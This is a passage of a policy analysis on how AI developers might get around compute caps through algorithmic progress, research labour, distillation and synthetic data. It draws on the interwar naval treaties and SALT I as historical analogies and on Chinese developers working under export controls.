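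Navies soon treated the 10,000-ton limit on each cruiser as a target. Japan had been building cruisers of 7,100 tons for 16 to 17 million yen each. It then started four of 10,000 tons, at about 22 million yen each, and the British Admiralty knew of no plans for more of the smaller type, according to an answer in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. A navy that expected its rivals to build 10,000-ton cruisers had little reason to build smaller ones.

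In April 1925 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, told Parliament how many ships each country had begun since the armistice of November 1918. Hansard (1925) gives these figures:

| | Cruisers | Destroyers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| United States | 10 | 94 | 33 |
| Japan | 19 | 54 | 45 |
| France | 5 | 24 | 23 |
| Italy | 2 | 21 | 4 |

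The count starts three years before the treaty, and the 1924 newspaper figures imply that the United States began nearly all of its ships in those three years. Japan and France fit the pattern of substitution better. Both used the missing limits to make up for having fewer capital ships, according to Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*, by the naval historian John Jordan. The countries that substituted early were therefore mainly those with small allowances, and the two leaders did so later.

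The navies eventually shifted to building cruisers, which the ratio cap left out. In February 1927 the British Empire had 11 cruisers under construction, Japan had 6 and the United States had 2 (Hansard, 1927). By November 1928 the British Empire had completed seven cruisers of 10,000 tons and was building six more, while the United States had completed none and was building eight (Hansard, 1928).

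According to a 1925 newspaper report in Papers Past, the programmes of all five powers totalled 2 battleships and 4 aircraft carriers, compared with 63 cruisers and 154 submarines.

The treaty did not cause all of this building. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) points out that several navies had started fast light cruisers before the conference met. The number of cruisers had also fallen since before the war. According to Hansard (1927), the British Empire had 112 in January 1914 and 48 in February 1927, and the five powers together went from 236 to 143. Some of the new ships were presumably replacements that Britain and others would have wanted anyway. The strongest evidence that the treaty affected construction is the jump in size to exactly 10,000 tons and the early building by Japan and France. Goldstein and Maurer find considerable merit in the argument that the treaty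 redirected the rivalry into the ships it had left uncapped.

The treaty also let each country build up to two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each by converting ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States did this with two unfinished battle cruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The treaty permitted this shift because carriers had their own ceiling, but few people in 1922 expected carriers to overtake the battleship. In December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Their main targets were the battleships the treaty had regulated, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

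### Geneva and London

In 1927 President Coolidge invited the five powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships. France and Italy declined, and the other three negotiated from 20 June to 4 August without reaching agreement. They could not settle the ratio for cruisers. Britain argued that equality in battleships did not mean equality overall, because it had a worldwide empire to defend.

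Britain at first slowed its building after the failure. In November the government postponed two of the three cruisers it had planned for that year, citing the situation after Geneva (Hansard, 1927). The United States expanded its plans, and by the time the powers met in London in 1930, it had a programme of 23 cruisers with 8-inch guns.

The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, got around the dispute by splitting cruisers into heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, with smaller guns. The United States received more heavy tonnage and Britain more light. Japan received 60% of the American figure for heavy cruisers, 70% for light cruisers and destroyers, and an equal allowance for submarines. Across all these types it had almost 70% of the American total, the share its naval leaders had sought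 for capital ships in 1921. The treaty also extended the pause in starting replacement battleships to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could use some allowances left over from the 1920s.

In the next table, the first column of figures comes from an answer in Hansard (1930) and counts finished cruisers less than 20 years old. The second is the sum of the treaty's ceilings for heavy and light cruisers.

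| | Cruiser tonnage, April 1930 | Ceiling, end of 1936 | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 327,111 | 339,000 | 4% |
| United States | 90,500 | 323,500 | 257% |
| Japan | 166,815 | 208,850 | 25% |

A British member of Parliament, Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy, complained that a conference on reducing armaments had let all these fleets grow. The First Lord, A. V. Alexander, replied that Kenworthy was ignoring ships under construction and the programmes that countries would otherwise have carried out. Alexander had a good case on heavy cruisers. The United States cut its planned total from 23 to 15 before 1936, with an option on three more. Britain cancelled three and stopped at 15, and Japan stayed at 12 instead of building more, according to Hansard (1930).

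The London treaty also counted aircraft carriers of every size. The Washington treaty had counted only those over 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not use up any of the carrier allowance, and Japan had already started building one, the *Ryujo*. The London treaty did leave out surface warships of up to 600 tons, and those of up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes.

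France and Italy did not accept the London ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain could not ignore what they built, since France was just across the Channel. Article 21 therefore allowed a party to exceed its limits if construction by a country that had not accepted them threatened its security, and the other two parties could then expand in proportion. An AI developer would probably want a similar clause before capping its compute if a third developer remained uncapped.

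### How the limits ended

Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, had to override the navy's general staff to accept the London treaty. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 a later government gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats Japan's withdrawal as a warning about formal AI agreements. It argues that Japan began unrestricted construction while the other countries had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The danger looks smaller given the treaty's terms, because notice from one party ended the agreement for all of them, and only at the end of 1936. The others therefore had two years to prepare and were then equally free of its ceilings.

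In 1936 Britain, France and the United States, but not Japan, signed a successor treaty that dropped the tonnage ratios and kept limits on individual ships. It lowered the maximum gun on a battleship to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if one of the Washington powers stayed out, according to the text from the National Library of New Zealand.

Capital-ship construction resumed quickly. In July 1937 Britain was building five battleships, and the United States and Japan two each (American figures in *The Leading Navies*, Papers Past, 1937). By December 1938, 25 capital ships were under construction or funded, excluding three that Japan was reportedly building (*Naval Armament*, National Library of New Zealand). Japan did not gain a numerical lead by leaving the treaty system, although Goldstein and Maurer argue that the system had kept Britain and the United States from rearming soon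 enough.

While the treaties lasted, the limits on the number of capital ships held well, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard and was difficult to hide. A ship's weight was easier to misstate. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over a thousand tons, while the *Pensacola* was 900 tons under it.

### What historians disagree about

Bruce Berkowitz, whom Goldstein and Maurer discuss, thinks the Washington treaty made little difference because domestic politics would have held down battleship spending without it. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, similarly argues that arms control follows political will and rarely creates it. Britain had already told its armed forces in 1919 to plan their budgets on the assumption of no great war for ten years.

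Maurer disagrees. He points out that earlier talks had failed, that Lloyd George, the British prime minister, was not optimistic enough to attend, and that most officials expected any agreement to let the United States finish its 1916 building programme. The original plan was to stop all construction, but Japan insisted on keeping a nearly finished battleship, the *Mutsu*, and Britain and the United States then demanded two new ships each. Japan also accepted its lower ratio only after they agreed not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Countries that had already decided to stop building would hardly have needed such hard bargaining.

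Historians also disagree about whether the agreement was wise. Corelli Barnett called the conference one of the major catastrophes of English history, because he thought Britain should have built new ships and renewed its alliance with Japan. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history in 1940, believed that the agreement had prevented an arms race but relied too much on hope. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) says John Jordan makes a strong case that the agreement achieved its limited aims and served all five countries fairly well.

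Substitution weakened the treaty but probably did not end it. The cruiser race led the three largest naval powers to negotiate again, and in 1930 they extended the limits to most of the ships they had left out. The system collapsed a few years later because Japan no longer accepted its place in the ratio. The two causes overlap to some extent, since the published ratio gave Japanese officers a specific inequality to resent.

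### SALT I and the warheads it did not count

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) interim agreement. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including some under construction. The agreement allowed at most 710 American submarine launchers and 950 Soviet ones.

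The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that it could aim at separate targets. By the mid-1970s it had 550 of them, alongside 504 older missiles with one warhead each:

550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads on 1,054 launchers

With one warhead each, the same launchers would have carried 1,054. American submarines received the Poseidon missile, which typically carried about ten warheads, and the Soviet Union later fitted its largest land-based missiles with up to ten each. Both countries stayed within the launcher limits while their arsenals grew.

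Missiles with several warheads, like cruisers, existed before the agreement, so the freeze cannot fully explain the shift to them. This case is closer to algorithmic progress than the cruiser case is, because the gain came from making each counted object more capable. A launcher with three warheads still counted as one launcher, just as a chip running a better training method still counts as one chip. Satellites could photograph silos but could not see inside a missile's nose cone, so launchers were the easiest thing to count but only a partial measure of destructive power.

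According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued at the time that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, and that something similar could happen if the two governments negotiated only about intercontinental nuclear weapons. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, limited launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, much as the London treaty had added limits on cruisers.

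### Counting ships and counting chips

The R Street Institute rejects the naval comparison, arguing that "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It reasons that the number of parameters, or weights, in a model is a poor measure of what the model can do. That is a good argument against a treaty on parameters, but a compute cap would count chips, which inspectors can do, as Sastry and colleagues argue.

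Tonnage was not an obvious unit either. Before 1922 countries measured their ships in different ways, and the treaty let finished ships keep their old national ratings. Tonnage also reveals little about a ship's guns, armour or age. But the negotiators needed a number that they could all calculate and that roughly tracked naval strength, and H100-equivalents could probably serve as well for AI hardware. R Street also objects that outsiders cannot distinguish a research programme that complies with an AI treaty from one that breaks it. That objection is harder to answer, because a count of chips does not show what they are used for.

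The treaty named all 70 capital ships that the five countries could initially keep. No agreement could list a million chips individually, and a developer could lose track of a few thousand.

Chips are also replaced much faster than ships. A capital ship had to serve for 20 years, and a navy could start building its replacement after 17, so a fleet of constant size replaced about a twentieth of its ships each year. If a developer triples its compute every year, two-thirds of that compute always comes from hardware less than a year old. The treaty's two-year notice period worked reasonably well when a battleship took about three years to build, because no country could produce a new fleet before its rivals responded. But the developer's compute would grow ninefold in two years. The Washington treaty also scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years, a period that would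 span several generations of chips.

Merchant ships posed a limited problem for the negotiators because even an ocean liner with 6-inch guns could not fight a battleship. The negotiators left these ships out of the count and banned peacetime preparations to arm them, apart from strengthening decks for guns of up to 6 inches. An AI chip used to answer customers' questions during the day, however, can train a model at night without any conversion, so exempting commercial chips from a compute cap would leave them just as useful for the work the cap was meant to limit.

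The Washington Naval Treaty barred its parties from selling or giving a warship to a foreign navy, and it applied the same size limits to warships they built for other countries. Those rules covered most of the ways a battleship could change hands. But a developer can rent thousands of chips for three months without owning any, and the cloud company can then rent the same chips to someone else. A transfer rule for compute would have to cover hours of use as well as ownership.

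## Replacing compute with better algorithms

A and B are again companies whose compute stays in a fixed ratio. A better training method makes a company's models more capable without changing its counted compute, just as extra warheads make a missile more powerful without changing the number of missiles counted. Whether this undermines the ratio depends on how fast A's methods improve compared with B's.

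Suppose B's algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and A's threefold. Both rates are illustrative. B then gains on A by a factor of two each year, so under a 2-to-1 cap the two have equal effective compute after one year. In general,

years until equality = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(B's yearly gain ÷ A's yearly gain)

For a 10-to-1 lead, that gives ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 3.3 years. If both companies improve at the same rate, even sixfold, the divisor is zero and B never catches up.

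A temporary secret also shifts the balance, but only by a fixed amount. Suppose both companies eventually use the same methods, whose efficiency triples each year, but B gets each one six months after A. A then stays about 1.7 (√3) times as efficient as B, so its 2-to-1 lead in compute becomes 3.5 to 1 in effective compute. If B had the head start instead, A's lead would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.

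### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train two years ago can be matched with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

The best-known historical estimate is also threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho that covers models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate applies to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text before its developer refines it. The gain over the whole period is about 22,000-fold.

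A later estimate is twice as high and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then related each model's score to its training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score and F the training FLOP. The slope k says how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same score with less compute by a factor of

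e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference. They are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, the paper tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median reduction in required compute across levels was 16× a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60×. For the following year, the paper predicts something like 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure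 would lie between 2× and 200×.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure excludes all gains made after pre-training, which have recently been large. MIRI's figure describes catching up, which is easier than going first because the follower knows the result is possible and can often copy the method. It may also be too high because developers increasingly tune their models to the standard tests, which makes newer models look better than they are.

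Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they get better results from the same training but use more compute each time they run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Under a cap that counts inference, the extra compute needed to run these models would offset some of that gain.

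In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list two more estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. They also warn that training compute since 2024 is known with confidence for only a few companies. In their simplest example, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

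The table shows what some of these rates would mean for a developer that wants to match a rival's present model with less compute.

| Source | Yearly gain | Wait until half the compute is enough | Wait until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 5 months | 15 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16 | 3 months | 10 months |
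| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

A will also have improved by then, so these waiting times measure how far B lags behind A, not when B will catch up. A party to a ratio cap would want to know how much faster one developer improves than the other, which none of these studies measures. The ratio between the two could stay the same even if the field as a whole improved sixtyfold.

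### Methods that work better at large scale

Shared improvements leave the ratio unchanged only if they help large and small developers equally. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the most important ones do not.

They tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. Starting with a small Transformer, they removed or replaced one modern feature at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older network design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. The total stayed below 100 even with published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested.

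They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to 2023 compute levels and estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

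Suppose A and B adopt a new method at the same time, and it doubles efficiency at the scale of B's largest training run but triples it at the scale of A's. Under a 2-to-1 cap, A's lead in effective compute grows to 3 to 1, even though neither company has kept its methods secret or added chips.

Such methods are also harder for a small developer to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these methods may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so a developer might need a lot of compute to recognise their value. They conclude that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

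The evidence is mixed, though. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested a version of its statistical model in which better methods change how performance grows with scale, and found a very small effect. Gundlach and colleagues ran direct experiments, but their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. The factor of 352 therefore depends on extending a trend well beyond the sizes they tested, and a small error in the trend's slope would change the result a lot. They also included no innovations after 2023 and left out reinforcement learning. Their case that large developers gain more is stronger than their case for any particular number.

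### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A developer also needs chips to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its models. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a product. If a cap cuts into that compute, A can try to compensate by hiring more researchers.

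Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is research labour and E is experimental compute. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so a developer with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research output.

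Suppose A starts with one unit each of labour and experimental compute, weighted equally, for an output of 1. The table shows how much labour A would need to keep its output at 1 after a cap reduces its experimental compute.

| Elasticity σ | Labour needed if compute halves | Labour needed if compute falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 2.9 | no amount is enough |
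| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The last row follows from the formula. When σ is 0.5, output stays below 2E however many people A hires, so when E is one half, output approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour and compute are substitutes in the baseline version of their model, but complements in a version that accounts for the size of the leading AI models.

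In the second version, an experiment has to be close to the size of the best models to be informative, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. A developer that quadruples the compute used in its largest training run can do only a quarter as many full-size experiments with the same chips.

If the baseline estimate is right, a cap on A's compute mostly makes its research more expensive. A could make up for a moderate cut by hiring more researchers, if it could find enough good ones. If the second estimate is right, A's chips limit how much research it can do, however many people it hires, and a tight cap would slow its search for algorithms as well as its training runs. A might soften the effect by keeping its largest models the same size, so that experiments stopped needing more compute, but it would give up some of the capability it was trying to recover.

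Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies settle the question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A company's spending gives a rough estimate of how much extra labour would offset a small cut in compute. If the company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% change in an input changes output by 1% times that input's share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, A would need about 2% more labour to offset each 1% cut in compute. Larger cuts take more labour per 1% to offset, and the elasticity determines how quickly that amount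 rises.

### When the researchers are AI systems

A could also replace scarce human researchers with AI agents, but the agents would use inference compute, so a cap that counts inference would limit them too. If the cap covered only training, A could fill a data centre with automated researchers without that compute counting toward the cap.

Counting inference doesn't completely close the gap, because better models do more research per chip. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as

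N = K × C^γ

where K is the inference compute devoted to research, C is the capability of the models and γ says how much capability is worth compared with running more copies. A cap limits K but leaves C free. The estimates they collect put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, on a scale where capability rises with training compute to the power of 6.5. If an efficiency gain works like extra training compute, doubling efficiency multiplies AI research labour by 2^(6.5γ), which is between 2 and 4. These numbers come from older studies with different tasks and models, so they are only a rough indication of how much A could gain without adding a chip.

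This creates a feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce better AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would speed up progress without any growth in compute or human labour. They multiply three responses:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1;
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable;
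- how much capability grows when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The product reaches 1 when the unknown middle term is about 0.15 (1 ÷ 6.5), meaning that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, makes AI research 15% more productive. The actual figure is estimated at about 9% since coding agents appeared and is thought to be rising.

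Above that threshold, a developer's progress could keep accelerating under a fixed cap, and a small lead in algorithms could quickly become a large one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judges that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold but calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI researchers as labour supplied by physical compute and deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It warns that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back progress even if AI systems did all the thinking.

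A ratio cap would at least apply both to the compute that runs AI researchers and to the compute they use for experiments. A would still have an advantage under a 2-to-1 rule, because it could run twice as many equally capable researchers as B and give them twice as many chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that companies with more compute could use AI to speed up their own research and pull further ahead, even if the compute gap stays the same.

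### Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese companies provide the closest thing to a natural experiment. The United States has restricted their supply of chips for several years, while their American competitors face no such limit. This has given the Chinese companies a strong reason to look for ways to use fewer chips.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's overall compute advantage over China at about tenfold, close to the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan give.

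Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute to catch up. The developer can invent better methods faster, copy its rival's methods, or train on the outputs of its rival's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the developer more than it helps the rival.

Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to innovate faster, if anything, because they can run more experiments and offer better pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. But scarce compute also gives a company a reason to be inventive. DeepSeek, for example, developed an attention method that saves memory and a reinforcement learning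 algorithm that needs less compute. A company with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

Copying a new method can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked, so this comparison can't show that it was better at inventing new methods.

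Copying also takes time and compute. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not let them skip most of the research. Richer companies can copy too, especially when Chinese developers publish their models.

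Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, seems to help the developer with less compute the most, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold. Epoch AI thinks a developer probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage even with all three methods together, though it says the evidence is limited.

The results so far fit that view. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind American ones on its capabilities index and that the gap had not changed much over time. It guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute had also stayed about the same. But Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

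A steady gap in both compute and capability implies that American and Chinese developers have become more efficient at about the same rate. The restrictions may have pushed Chinese developers to find ways to use less compute, but American developers have found or copied such methods at a similar pace. Astral Codex Ten goes further and argues that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary miscount chips. It says researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could to improve efficiency.

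According to Astral Codex Ten, a tenfold gap in compute might correspond to a lag of one or two years. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute stays constant, a developer with a tenth of the compute is about two years behind. If its compute also triples every year, the lag is about one year.

The experiment is hard to interpret because Chinese developers have trained on American chips that they stockpiled before the controls or bought from smugglers. The Institute for Progress, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, projects that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad through cloud services. Anyone who counts only their legal purchases will credit better algorithms with some of the gains that came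 from those chips.

Distillation has a similar effect, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from the rival's compute. Tuning models to popular tests can also make a developer look more efficient than it is. These problems mostly exaggerate how well algorithms have replaced compute in China. But some Chinese companies may prefer to build cheap models for a wide market, in which case their results on difficult tests would understate what they could do.

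The experiment also involves a much larger gap than many caps would allow. If copying and distillation are worth several times more compute, they could easily make up for a twofold gap but not a tenfold one. A 2-to-1 cap would therefore give the company with more chips much less security than a 10-to-1 cap. That company would also find substitution easier than Chinese developers have, because it would still have more compute than its rival for testing new ideas.

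### Publishing the research

A cap could deal with secret gains by requiring developers to share their methods. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes this rule, which it calls total research transparency, as part of a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects would "basically publish everything about how they train AI models" and what happens in their research clusters.

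Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an arrangement in which anyone could see almost everything that an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and network designs, and could run the same experiments. Developers would still protect their model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

Under a ratio cap, required publication would mainly shorten the time during which one developer has a method that the other lacks. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a six-month head start gives a 1.7-fold advantage in efficiency, while a one-month head start gives only a 1.1-fold advantage. If they improve tenfold a year, the advantages are 3.2-fold and 1.2-fold. Publication would also reduce the reward for finding new methods, since a company that spent heavily on research would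 have to share the results with its rivals immediately.

Companies would resist it for the same reason. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. If a cap allowed company A twice as much compute as company B, whichever company had the better algorithms would probably object to publishing them. If A's were twice as efficient as B's, publication would cut A's effective lead from 4-to-1 to 2-to-1. If B's were twice as efficient, the companies would be level before publication, and A would regain its 2-to-1 lead afterward.

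Publishing methods that work better at large scale would not remove the advantage they give A, either. B could read about them on the same day as A and still gain less, so a rule that made all research public might help B less than it seems to.

Another objection concerns everyone outside the agreement. In a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, making limits on large data centres largely useless. Smaller improvements would cause a smaller version of the same problem. If published methods became three times as efficient each year, an outsider using them on 10,000 H100-equivalents would have as much effective compute after two years as 90,000 give today. The commenter would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and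 station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

Kokotajlo's side replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to stricter measures if they became politically possible. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not keep an efficient algorithm from the two governments. Each could run it covertly, and the agreement might then collapse even if nobody else had the method.

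Besides relying on publication, *Plan A* would deliberately slow algorithmic progress and let most improvement come from more training compute, which is almost the reverse of a compute cap. One participant in the discussion preferred a version closer to a cap, with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and slower but continuing algorithmic progress, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

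Planned Obsolescence expects governments will most likely have to settle for a narrower arrangement in which outside auditors see the research but the public does not. Auditors could tell the parties to a compute cap that A's methods had become more efficient, but B still wouldn't have those methods. If A's efficiency were 1.5 times B's, the parties would have to lower A's permitted compute from 2 times B's to about 1.3 times to bring the effective ratio back to 2.

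## Replacing compute with data and with rivals' model outputs

A and B are again companies under a 2-to-1 compute cap. Even if they published all their methods, one of them could still train on better data, which another company can make on chips that the agreement doesn't count. The real cases mostly involve Chinese and American developers.

| Route | What the developer obtains | What it gains | Whose compute makes it |
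|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data and practice environments | Specialists' worked answers; simulated tasks with automatic checks | Skills that ordinary text teaches poorly | Hardly any, until the developer's own model practises |
| Distillation | Answers from a rival's model | Part of the rival's capability, without repeating its research | The rival's |
| Commissioned synthetic data | Text that an outside firm's models write and grade | More and cleaner training text | The outside firm's |
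| Stockpiling | Data the developer generates before the cap starts | Less generation to do under the cap | The developer's own, before anyone counts it |

### Experts and practice environments

A developer might pay doctors to write out how they reached a diagnosis, or programmers to correct a model's code. It can also buy reinforcement learning environments. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a software project, with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has completed them.

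Writing the tasks takes human work and very little compute, so buying them doesn't show up in A's compute count, but the model's attempts at them do if the cap covers inference. A can run only so many attempts on a fixed number of chips, so it spends money on better-chosen tasks or checks that are harder to fool, which help the model learn more from each attempt. If B buys from the same suppliers, the gain cancels out of the ratio, as it does with a shared algorithm. An exclusive contract would limit the gain to one developer.

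Much less is public about the compute savings from expert data than about those from distillation. AI models now also help build reinforcement learning environments, which blurs the line between human and synthetic data. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used Claude for work on such environments, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

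### The compute inside purchased data

Synthetic data is training data that AI models produce. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it writes, every active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter and token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. For N active parameters and D tokens:

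generation ≈ 2ND

training ≈ 6ND

Suppose A trains a model with 100 billion active parameters (N = 10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (D = 10¹³) that an outside firm generated with a model of the same size. Generating the tokens takes 2ND = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them takes 6ND = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A's count includes only the training, so it omits a quarter of the total.

The firm will probably throw away much of what its model writes. If it generates eight candidates for each one it keeps, generation costs 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the outside share rises to about 73%. With k candidates per kept answer,

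outside share = k × generator's size ÷ (k × generator's size + 3 × size of A's model)

where size means active parameters.

| Size of the generator | One candidate | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of A's model | 3% | 21% |
| Same as A's model | 25% | 73% |
| Ten times A's model | 77% | 96% |

If another model of the same size reads all eight candidates to grade them, it uses a further 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the outside share to 84%. The formulas leave out the compute for reading prompts and the extra compute that long texts require.

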